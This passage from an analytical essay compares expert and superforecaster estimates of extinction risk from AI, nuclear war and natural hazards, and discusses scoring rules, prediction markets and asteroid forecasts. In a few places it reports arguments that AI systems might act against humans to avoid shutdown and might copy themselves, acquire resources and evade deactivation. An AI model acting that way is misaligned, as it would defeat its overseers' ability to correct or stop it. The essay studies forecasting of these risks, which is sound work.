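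Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider extinction risk a priority. The experts may therefore have been more worried than others in their fields. The superforecasters who took part may also have been more worried than other superforecasters. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong about these risks.

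### The median forecasts

The table gives the median probability of extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100. The expert figures for AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens come from specialists in those subjects.

| Cause of extinction | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
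| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Non-anthropogenic causes | 0.0043% | 0.004% | about 1 |

Non-anthropogenic causes are those outside human control, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and solar flares. The category excludes natural pathogens, for which superforecasters gave a separate risk estimate of 0.0018%.

The figures for pathogens deserve less weight than the others. The tournament's funders worried that debating engineered diseases might spread dangerous ideas, so participants answered those questions in a separate survey. One biology expert later said this policy was partly why they couldn't persuade the superforecasters. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* says both groups thought biological risk was less likely to cause extinction than AI or nuclear war. That fits the superforecasters' medians, but the biology experts' 1% is higher than the nuclear experts' 0.55%.

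The groups were closer together on catastrophes, which kill more than 10% of humanity. Superforecasters gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and experts gave 20%. Their medians were 2.13% and 12% for a catastrophe caused by AI, and 0.05% and 0.09% for one with a non-anthropogenic cause. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, at 4%, but much less likely to cause extinction.

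For AI, the forecasters' median probability of extinction was about 18% of their median probability of catastrophe. For nuclear war, it was about 2%. These ratios roughly indicate how often they expected a catastrophe to lead to extinction. People who survive a nuclear war can start to rebuild, but an AI system that caused a catastrophe might still be active afterwards.

One main dispute was whether AI could reach the last survivors. Sceptics argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Worried participants answered that it might use engineered diseases or technologies not yet invented, and that it might need to succeed only once. The two groups also disagreed about earlier steps in the argument. Sceptics expected progress to slow, regulators to step in, and people to refuse to put AI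 in charge of critical systems. Worried participants thought people would hand over control because AI would be much more efficient, and that AI systems might act against humans to avoid being shut down.

### How the deadline changes the ranking

For superforecasters, AI ranked below natural hazards in the short run and far above them in the long run.

| Superforecasters' median chance of extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
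|---|---|---|---|
| Non-anthropogenic causes | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| Nuclear war | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI figure divided by non-anthropogenic | 0.25 | 21 | 88 |

The figures for natural hazards work out at about 1 in 2 million per year for every deadline, as they should for a hazard with a constant rate. The AI figures rise much faster with later deadlines because the superforecasters thought dangerous systems were unlikely to exist by 2030. Their answers therefore support a claim like LeCun's for the 2020s but contradict it for the century as a whole.

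In relative terms, AI experts disagreed with superforecasters most about the near future. The experts' median probability of extinction by AI was 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100, which are 200, 37 and 8 times the superforecasters' figures. Comparing only the 2100 forecasts makes the two groups look closer than they were.

Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between hazards and differ only about their absolute size, which is roughly true of nuclear war and natural hazards but not of AI. Ord's figure for nuclear war is 10 times his figure for all natural hazards, and the superforecasters' is 17 times theirs. Ord's AI figure is 100 times his nuclear one, while the superforecasters' is only 5 times theirs. The superforecasters thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction, but by a much smaller margin than Ord did.

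Hadshar also lists a Metaculus forecast of a 1.9% chance of extinction by AI before 2100. That is between the estimates of the tournament's two groups, although Metaculus may define the event differently.

### Whether measured hazards produce more agreement

If people disagree about AI risk mainly because AI catastrophes have no measured frequency, they should agree more about asteroids and volcanoes. The median forecasts fit this idea well. Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same probability for non-anthropogenic extinction, but their estimates for each of the other risks differed about sevenfold or more. Karger considers this one of the most interesting results. If experts were simply more pessimistic or worse at estimating small probabilities, their estimate of natural risk should have been higher too.

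The spread of individual forecasts fits the idea much less well. The next table shows the range that covers the middle 90% of forecasts for all participants combined, excluding those who answered exactly zero.

| Extinction by 2100 | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Ratio of 95th to 5th, as annual risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 1.1 million | 1% | 37% | 489,000 |
| Non-anthropogenic causes | 1 in 6.6 million | 0.005% | 1% | 66,500 |
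| Nuclear war | 1 in 140,000 | 0.1% | 4% | 5,760 |

Forecasters disagreed most about AI, as expected. But their estimates for natural extinction spanned a range more than ten times as wide as their estimates for nuclear war, even though there is no known frequency for wars that nearly wipe out humanity.

Two groups can have the same median even if the people within each group disagree widely. On natural hazards, both groups apparently had similar proportions of high and low estimates, so their medians matched, whereas on AI a person's view correlated with their group. The participants may also have started from the same published figures, such as Ord's, which would make the match weaker evidence of independent agreement.

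The forecasts probably vary so widely because measured frequencies cover only part of the calculation. The chance that an impact kills everyone is still a judgement, as the gap between Ord's and Salotti's estimates showed. The forecasters also had to add supervolcanoes and every other natural cause, and to write down probabilities far smaller than any they would normally use. Nine of the 159 people who answered the question gave a risk of exactly zero, which can't be right given known impacts and eruptions, though some of them may have rounded down.

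Humanity's record of survival rules out some of the high answers for natural hazards, but nothing comparable can rule out the 37% for AI. The 95th percentile for natural hazards corresponds to an annual risk of about 1 in 7,800. At that rate, humans would have had about a 1 in 160 billion chance of surviving for 200,000 years. That risk is also nearly twice the most cautious upper bound that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated. Someone could defend such an estimate only by assuming that the population had often fallen below 5,000 and recovered, or that modern people are much more vulnerable to nature than their ancestors were.

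These high answers also affect the average. The arithmetic mean of the forecasts for natural extinction is about 1 in 12,000 per year, which is again above that most cautious bound. The median is about 1 in 1.6 million. The choice of average therefore changes how AI compares with natural hazards:

| Way of averaging annual risks | AI | Non-anthropogenic causes | AI divided by non-anthropogenic |
|---|---|---|---|
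| Median | 0.0129% | 0.000064% | 200 |
| Geometric mean | 0.0055% | 0.000047% | 117 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.120% | 0.0084% | 14 |

Forecasters rate the risk from AI as higher each time, so we can be much more confident in the ranking than in any estimate of how many times greater the AI risk is.

Disagreement about AI was wider in some groups than in others. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered, the highest estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, but two gave far lower ones. The 15 specialists in general existential risk gave estimates within one or two orders of magnitude of each other. That is close agreement for this tournament, but the group is very small, and people who are skeptical of existential risk rarely specialize in it.

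The AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude. Experts who expect dangerous AI this century can agree fairly well on forecasts for 2100 and still disagree about whether such AI could arrive within eight years.

### Why so few people changed their minds

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, few people on either side changed their minds during four months of argument. This was true even of the most active participants, although participants could earn money by persuading others.

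In their 2025 article, Karger and colleagues suggest that the result is less puzzling if participants mostly looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought than if they weighed each piece of evidence and adjusted their probabilities to match. Participants may have looked for confirmation more freely when no outcome would embarrass them for decades. Consistent with this explanation, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

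The first of those findings also has an innocent explanation, since someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s would make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The second is harder to explain innocently, because worried participants had months to learn what the others thought.

Among both superforecasters and AI experts, people with better reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted others' forecasts, tended to give lower estimates of risk. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction by AI, and the best-scoring fifth of AI experts had a median of 0.24%, against 3% for all AI experts. These figures are reassuring only if reciprocal scores measure good judgement about the distant future. People who assume that others share their views will score badly whenever their views are unusual, even if those views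 are correct. The 0.24% figure comes from only five experts. The superforecasters scored higher than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had discussed forecasts with each other for years.

Several participants blamed the format for the lack of persuasion. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. Feedback often took more than a week, and by then they had forgotten the details. Their team had about a dozen members, mostly anonymous. Another participant wanted live calls instead of comment threads. A third gave dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. With so many experts leaving, some teams may have had few people to argue that the risks were high.

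The institute later brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI to test whether more time would help them agree. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject, but they hardly converged, even though Karger thinks they came to understand each other's arguments well.

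The institute also asked them which events before 2030 would change their minds. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the answer to the most useful of these questions would be expected to narrow the initial gap of around 25 percentage points by only about one point. Sceptics gave a 1% chance that an independent evaluator would find AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. If that happened, they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold increase that would still leave them far below the worried group.

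The two sides did agree on some large questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing. The sceptics gave 30%, so most of them evidently thought AI could be dangerous but expected the danger to come later.

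At 1 in 2 million per year, natural hazards would have about a 0.05% chance of causing extinction in a thousand years. The sceptics' 30% for AI also covers outcomes other than extinction, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but even these sceptics appear to regard AI as the greater danger over that period.

### What the estimates have in common

In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and biological risks. Karger suggests that this may come from a general belief about how fragile the world is. Someone who expects governments to fail in a crisis will give a higher estimate for every catastrophe.

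If forecasters' estimates for different catastrophes are correlated because each person's general outlook affects all of them, part of a person's AI estimate has nothing to do with AI. The ratio between two of one person's estimates can remove this shared error. Suppose someone puts AI extinction at 5% and nuclear extinction at 0.5%, and an overly gloomy view of governments has made both figures ten times too high. The correct figures would be 0.5% and 0.05%, but AI would still be ten times the greater risk. This advantage is lost when the two estimates come from different people. Even one person's ratio can be distorted by errors that affect only AI, such as a wrong guess about how fast the technology will improve.

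The groups also agreed fairly well about priorities. The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time, except that superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear war than to AI in the survey after the tournament.

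Superforecasters put AI first when they were adding to existing efforts and second when they started from nothing, even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as one caused by AI. Hadshar suggests that they considered AI underfunded compared with what the world already spends on nuclear risk, which would explain the change in ranking.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

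By mid-2025, the outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Those 38 covered AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant subject were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

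Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. These rules do well when most questions concern slow trends or rare events that don't happen. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

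The groups of forecasters were equally accurate overall, but they made large errors on particular subjects, and badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to results that AI systems later achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
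| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were also surprised, but they did better on all four. On the Olympiad, they gave the true outcome 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts, but this assumes the surprises were independent. They probably weren't, since better language models would raise all four results together. The results are still evidence that the experts understood AI progress better, but much weaker evidence than 65 to 1.

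By contrast, forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

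Experts predicted faster change than superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. The hydrogen price forecasts are a good reason not to conclude from the AI results alone that specialists are better guides to new technology in general.

### What this accuracy record says about AI risk

People who thought AI risk was low because progress would be slow now have a reason to raise their estimates. The size of the change depends on how much of their confidence came from expecting slow progress. The institute asked about this in a survey after the tournament, in which superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or that had a comparably profound effect.

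| Median chance of extinction by 2100 | No assumption | If general AI exists by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% |
| Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' | 9 | 6 |

The first column differs from the tournament's medians because not everyone answered the later survey. A superforecaster with these views who became certain that general AI would arrive by 2070 should raise their estimate about fourfold. If it arrived decades earlier, the increase could be larger, since there would be more time before 2100 for something to go wrong. But experts would raise their estimates too, and most of the gap between the groups would remain because they disagree mainly about what happens after such systems exist.

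Forecasts of economic growth show a similar pattern. AI experts gave about a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The two groups were much closer on when advanced AI would arrive. The experts' median was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. The superforecasters expected capable AI but thought that regulation and slow adoption would limit its effects.

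The superforecasters' answers are not fully consistent. If advanced AI has at least an even chance of existing by 2060, and extinction has a 1% chance once it does, the risk should be at least 0.5%, more than twice their 0.225%. The questions defined advanced AI differently, and these figures are group medians, not one person's answers. Still, some superforecasters may have thought the risk was higher than they said when asked directly.

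We can't tell from forecasters' short-run accuracy whether 0.38% or 3% is closer to the truth. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. Among the public, people who made more accurate short-run forecasts tended to give lower estimates of every risk. But the public was much less accurate overall, and part of the pattern may come from people who answered both kinds of question carelessly.

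Before the results came in, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that they would do little to show which group was right, because worried and unworried participants had made similar short-run forecasts. He compared this to seeing only the start of a curve that could turn out to be flat or exponential. He also warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' forecasts, because both could be too high or both too low.

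Short-run evidence can be more useful if people say beforehand what they would conclude from it. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried this in a pilot with the institute, asking 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would change, under several hypothetical scenarios. With only 18 people, the pilot is more useful for finding where forecasters disagree than for producing an estimate.

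### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, experts expected it by 2050 and superforecasters by 2047.

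The definition required a commercial system to outperform 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. In 2022, superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. Now they expected it three years earlier than experts. The definitions and participants have changed, so the dates don't show how far anyone's views moved, but superforecasters no longer expect advanced AI later than experts do, at least on this question.

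The same people did change their answers to another LEAP question, which asked how large an effect AI will have had by 2040. On its scale, 8 is comparable to electricity, 9 to agriculture and 10 to the rise of humans. Among those who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The scale measures how much AI changes the world, so a 10 could be wonderful or fatal. Asked about AI's overall effect in the United States over the next 20 years, about 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected it to be positive.

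AI progress may also be faster than these forecasts. One question used METR's measure of the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours. That was more than four-fifths of the increase experts had expected by the end of the year.

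Readers also need to check what LEAP's percentages refer to, because some of its questions, including the one on general AI, are about what the panel will agree on later. A forecast of that agreement can differ from a forecast of the event, for example if someone expects the other panellists to be slow to recognise general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected an early report after a critic pointed out an error involving a question of this kind, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

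LEAP covers only AI, so it can't update the comparison with nuclear war or natural hazards. Combining it with surveys of other risks would be unreliable, because two groups of superforecasters can differ widely about the same hazard. In a study that the institute ran with the Open Nuclear Network, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and nuclear experts gave 5%. In the 2022 tournament, a different group of superforecasters had given a 1.83% chance that nuclear war would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. The tournament group gave nearly twice the probability to an event about 80 times as deadly, and the five extra years are too few to explain the difference. A gap of similar size between AI in one survey and nuclear war in another is therefore little evidence that one risk is greater.

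The tournament therefore remains the better source for comparing hazards, although its forecasts date from before ChatGPT. Its next large set of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Others cover deaths from nuclear weapons and from new disease outbreaks. The institute also plans to check whether the people who did best over eight years have different views about extinction from the rest.

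## Whether very small probabilities can be checked

The tournament's 2030 questions will help show who forecasts ordinary events well, but that may not help much in choosing between someone who puts AI extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 1 in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no realistic track record could show which forecaster is right, because the usual scoring methods barely penalize overestimates of rare events. They are right about AI extinction, but their argument does not hold for all rare events.

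### Two ways to score a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives an event the probability *p*, and let *x* be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared gap between the two:

Brier score = (*p* − *x*)²

A lower Brier score is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so it is ln *p* if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores zero and all others score below zero.

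| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Log score, no event | Log score, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.105 | −2.3 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.010 | −4.6 |
| 1 in a million | almost 0 | almost 1 | −0.000001 | −13.8 |
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | minus infinity |

The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper, so forecasters get the best average score by reporting the true probability, but the two rank wrong forecasts differently. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) considers an event with a true chance of 1 in 1,000. On average, the Brier score ranks a forecast of zero above any forecast higher than 2 in 1,000, while the logarithmic score ranks zero below every other forecast.

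The Brier score gives the best average score to forecasters who report the true probability, but it penalizes forecasters only lightly for calling rare events impossible. *The problem with the Brier score* goes too far in concluding that the score encourages people to give rare events probabilities that are too small. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

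### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, but never gives a probability below 1%. The two forecast separate sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor say each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the better Brier score. They conclude that a systematic overestimate of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

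Their derivation calls G's floor ε, here 0.01. Only a fraction ε of the events fall below the floor, and on those G does worse by roughly ε in logarithmic score or ε² in Brier score. Averaged over all events, the gap is about ε² in logarithmic score or ε³ in Brier score. Individual scores vary much more by luck, with a variance of about 0.1 by their estimate, so an average over *N* events has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/*N*). *N* therefore has to be around 1/ε⁴ to detect the gap with the logarithmic score, or 1/ε⁶ with the Brier score.

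The algebra is correct, and the constants make the problem look even worse for the logarithmic score. The gap is ε²/4, or 0.000025, and the variance is 0.25, so each forecaster needs about 2 billion forecasts.

But nearly all of that luck comes from questions on which F and G are equally good. An 80% forecast scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't, so one forecaster may score better by chance. This luck cancels out if both answer the same questions, because their forecasts are identical whenever the true probability is 1% or more.

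Here is the calculation for shared questions, using the logarithmic score:

1. If the true probability *p* is at least ε, the two scores are equal.
2. If *p* is below ε and nothing happens, F gains about ε − *p* on G. If the event happens, F loses ln(ε/*p*).
3. F's average advantage per question is therefore the integral of *p* ln(*p*/ε) + ε − *p* from 0 to ε, which is ε²/4.
4. The variance of the difference is the average of its square, which is also about ε²/4.
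5. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations, so *N* = 1.645² × (ε²/4) ÷ (ε²/4)² ≈ 10.8/ε², or about 108,000.

Only 1% of those questions, about 1,080, have true probabilities below 1%, and the other 107,000 contribute nothing. Repeating the calculation with the Brier score gives an average advantage of ε³/3, a variance of ε⁴/3 and a total of about 81,000 questions.

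| Scoring rule | Separate questions (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Shared questions | Shared questions with *p* below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100 million | 108,000 | 1,080 |
| Brier | 1 trillion | 81,000 | 810 |

These totals are slightly too low, because only about five of the 1,080 rare events would happen and the bell curve is only roughly accurate for such small counts. A more exact calculation for the logarithmic score gives about 140,000 questions, 1,400 of them rare. That is still more than most people will ever answer, but about a thousandth of the original figure.

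An even simpler check is to ignore the scores and count the events. G gave 1% to each of those 1,080 questions, which implies about 11 events, but only about 5 happen. A larger exaggeration takes fewer questions to detect. If someone gives 1% to events that really have a 1 in a million chance, then after 300 such questions they will almost certainly have seen no events. If the true chance were 1%, they would see none only 5% of the time.

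Telling apart forecasts that are closer together takes much more data. Serafini and colleagues compared forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 3,000 on the same 10,000 simulated events. The higher forecast implies that 10 of these events would occur, and the lower one about 3. Even when one of the two forecasts was exactly right, the result was too uncertain to choose between them in 70% to 85% of cases.

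People can detect overestimates of rare events if they can score enough similar forecasts. Extinction caused by AI is a single event, so there is no such set to score. A good record on other rare events would help only if the same skill applied to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster who has predicted elections very accurately and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe the announcement, despite the forecaster's record. This is the better argument for their conclusion, and it doesn't depend on the trillion forecasts.

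### Whether scoring rewards high guesses

Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that scoring pushes estimates of AI risk upwards. Under the logarithmic score, someone who assigns zero probability to an event that happens gets an infinite penalty and can never recover, whereas the penalty for an overestimate is small. They say that a forecaster with only a vague idea of the risk should therefore report the high end of the range.

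The infinite penalty applies only to a forecast of exactly zero. For other forecasts, the average penalty matters. If the true chance is 0.1%, we can compare the average penalties for two wrong forecasts with that for the right one.

| Forecast | Log score lost if nothing happens | Log score lost if the event happens | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (ten times too high) | 0.0090 | −2.3 (a gain) | 0.0067 |
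| 0.01% (ten times too low) | −0.0009 (a gain) | 2.3 | 0.0014 |

On average, the tenfold overestimate receives a penalty almost five times as large as the tenfold underestimate does. With the Brier score, the ratio is a hundred to one.

There is a real asymmetry, but it concerns when the forecaster pays. Overestimates lose a little on almost every question, while underestimates lose a lot on rare occasions. In a short contest, that favours people who guess too low. Given 20 independent events with a 1% chance each, there is an 82% chance that none of them happens, in which case someone who said "1 in a million" every time beats someone who correctly said 1%. Extinction is the extreme case. Anyone alive to score the forecasts would find that it hadn't happened, so scoring by outcomes would favour an answer of zero. (The XPT's long-range questions avoided this by using reciprocal scoring.)

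Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1 in a million and a 10% chance that it is 1%. Her average is about 0.1%, and a proper scoring rule rewards her for reporting that. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in a footnote, but suggest that the median may be closer to what we mean by her true belief. Her median is 1 in a million, about a thousand times lower than her average.

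The average is the better forecast. If she faced 1,000 independent questions like this one, about 100 would carry the 1% risk, and about one event would happen. Reporting 0.1% each time predicts that correctly, while reporting the median predicts a thousandth of an event. The average gives the worse possibility only its proper weight, as in the model-error formula, though it may look inflated. She would lose an average of 0.0067 by reporting 1%, the top of her range, which is more than the 0.0059 she would lose by reporting the bottom.

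A forecaster might still report a higher probability than she believes if she feared one terrible score more than a slightly worse average, for instance because one such score would ruin her reputation. Some forecasters may well think this way, but a forecaster who wants the best average score has no reason under the scoring rule to overstate the probability.

### How forecasts below 5% have turned out

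Forecasting tournaments provide less evidence about rare events than their size suggests. The tournaments in which superforecasters made their name had over 400 questions in four years, but the questions were chosen to cover events that experts had judged 10% to 90% likely (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022). Their paper, *False Dichotomy Alert*, was a reply to Nassim Taleb and his colleagues, who had called superforecasting a "masquerade" because it can't measure extreme risks. Tetlock and his colleagues answered that it was never meant to, and agreed that nobody had tested whether its methods work on such risks. They also agreed that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefits to fade as events get rarer. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) did include many unlikely events, but the Forecasting Research Institute notes that there were far fewer than a thousand of them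 and that none happened.

Metaculus has more questions but few long-range ones. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, an analysis from March 2023, covers 2,337 resolved questions. Only 8 had been open long enough to score a forecast made five years ahead. On AI questions, the community's average Brier score was 0.237, hardly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Metaculus's weighted combination of the same people's forecasts did much better, at 0.168. The analysis gives no separate results for forecasts below 5%.

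Prediction markets come closest to the thousand rare questions in the calculation above. On Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 5 cents roughly means a 5% chance. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, collected 313,972 Kalshi prices, of which 106,209 were between 1 and 10 cents. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average. Even allowing for fees, the events must have happened less than half as often as the prices implied, at least when every price counts equally. (The sample is less independent than it looks, because the prices come from 46,282 contracts, some of them recorded on 11 different days.)

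This is the kind of overestimate that is supposed to be undetectable. It has a long history, and gamblers call it the favourite–longshot bias. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 20,000 horse races in which bettors overrated the outsiders.

Other data suggest a milder bias. Becker's *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets* reports, from 72.1 million Kalshi trades, that 5-cent contracts won 4.18% of the time. The bias was proportionally larger for 1-cent "yes" contracts, whose buyers lost 41% on average, which suggests a true chance of about 0.6%. Counting every trade gives busy markets more weight, which may explain part of the difference from the 60% loss.

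On Polymarket, even the direction of the bias depends on how the markets are weighted. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examined 576,084 markets with purchases below 10 cents. Buyers lost 6.3% when each market counted equally and 19.3% per dollar spent, though the second estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with no loss. Many markets belong to the same event, such as an election with a separate market for each candidate. When each event counted equally, buyers gained 4.1%.

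When each market counted equally, the unlikely outcomes happened slightly more often than their prices implied, by 0.24 percentage points, even though buyers lost money. Suppose a 1-cent contract has a true chance of 0.5% and an 8-cent contract has a true chance of 9%. On average, the first loses half its price and the second gains 12.5%, so the average return is a loss of about 19%. But the prices imply an average probability of 4.5%, which is a quarter of a point below the true average of 4.75%. An error that is small in percentage points can be very large as a multiple, and when people argue about a risk like extinction, they are arguing about the multiple.

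Prices also get less reliable further ahead. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied 429,000 contracts on the two exchanges and found that unlikely outcomes were more overpriced at long horizons, especially in politics. Le's fitted curve for the week before closing implies that a political contract priced at 10 cents has a true chance of about 2%, ignoring a smaller correction. Le left out prices below 5 cents, so the study provides no evidence about how reliable they are.

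Market prices differ from forecasts in two ways that limit their use as evidence that forecasters exaggerate AI risk. First, a price isn't quite a measure of belief, since some people buy cheap contracts for the thrill of a large payout, as they do lottery tickets. Second, Kalshi doesn't allow prices below 1 cent, the same floor as forecaster G's, so even if all its traders agreed that something had a 1 in a million chance, the price couldn't show it. The markets therefore give useful evidence about calibration at 5%, some at 1%, and none at the probabilities people usually give for asteroid risk.

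### Asteroids that people predicted would hit

NASA and the European Space Agency each publish a list of known objects that have some chance of hitting Earth in the next century. Each list has more than a thousand entries, most with chances far below 1%. Better estimates of the objects' orbits rule out most of these impacts long before they could happen, as with 2024 YR4.

Impact probabilities that start near zero and then fall to zero are only a weak test of calibration. If a thousand objects each have a 1 in a million chance of impact, the expected number of impacts is 0.001, so seeing none is very little evidence that the estimates were right. Objects at 1% or more would be a better test, since about one in a hundred of those at 1% should hit. But large objects seldom reach 1%. Apophis peaked at 2.7% and 2024 YR4 at 3.1%, and both turned out to be harmless. If those figures were exactly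 right, there was a 94% chance that neither would hit.

Astronomers have correctly predicted the impacts of at least ten small asteroids, usually with only hours of warning. In October 2008, a telescope in Arizona picked up an asteroid about 4 metres across, later named 2008 TC3. Astronomers calculated that it would hit northern Sudan in less than a day, and it did. Searchers later collected pieces of it from the desert. For each of the predicted impacts, the calculated probability rose towards certainty, and the asteroid arrived where and when astronomers had predicted.

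These hits are strong evidence that astronomers can work out where a known object is going. The evidence also applies to large asteroids, because gravity acts on them in the same way and they are easier to track: they are brighter, and telescopes can follow them for years. It therefore supports the statement that no known large asteroid will hit Earth this century.

Successful predictions of small impacts give much less support to the estimated rate of very large ones. That rate comes from estimates of how many objects exist and how often an average one hits, and correctly predicting the path of a 4-metre rock tests neither estimate. The predictions also cover only known objects. Nobody had detected the asteroid, about 20 metres across, that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013 and injured well over a thousand people. Predicting small impacts also can't show how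 many people would survive a huge one.

AI developers could build a similar record for small failures. They could forecast how often a system will take a forbidden action in a million tasks, then run the tasks and count. This would test probabilities of 1 in 10,000 or lower, which no forecasting tournament has managed. But it would be harder to extrapolate from these failures to the end of humanity than from 2008 TC3 to a 10 km asteroid. Astronomers can track the large asteroids and apply the same equations to them, while nobody has an equation that relates forbidden actions in a test to the end of humanity.

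## Using the comparison to make a decision

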